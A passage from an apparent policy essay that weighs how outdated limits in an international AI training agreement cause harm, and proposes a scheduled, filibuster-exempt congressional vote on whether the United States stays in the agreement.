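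Outdated limits differ in their effects, although the table treats them all as worthless. A limit that has become too loose still restrains the largest training runs, while one that is too strict deprives people of useful technology and gives companies a reason to lobby for exit. If advanced AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, losing the agreement at one election could do permanent harm, and a few years of excessive strictness would be well worth accepting to avoid that. If the danger is much smaller, the harm comes mainly from the limits themselves.

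Adjusting the terms cannot settle that disagreement, because no technical body can decide whether the agreement should exist. Congress could schedule a vote in the third year of each presidential term on whether to stay in the agreement, exempt that vote from the filibuster, and forbid withdrawal at other times except by an ordinary act of Congress. A new president who wanted to leave would normally have to keep enough support through the midterm elections. One election would rarely be enough to end the agreement, and a minority of senators could not preserve it indefinitely. The drawback is that the United States would have to wait at least two years to leave an agreement that most voters had already rejected, unless its opponents could pass an act sooner.
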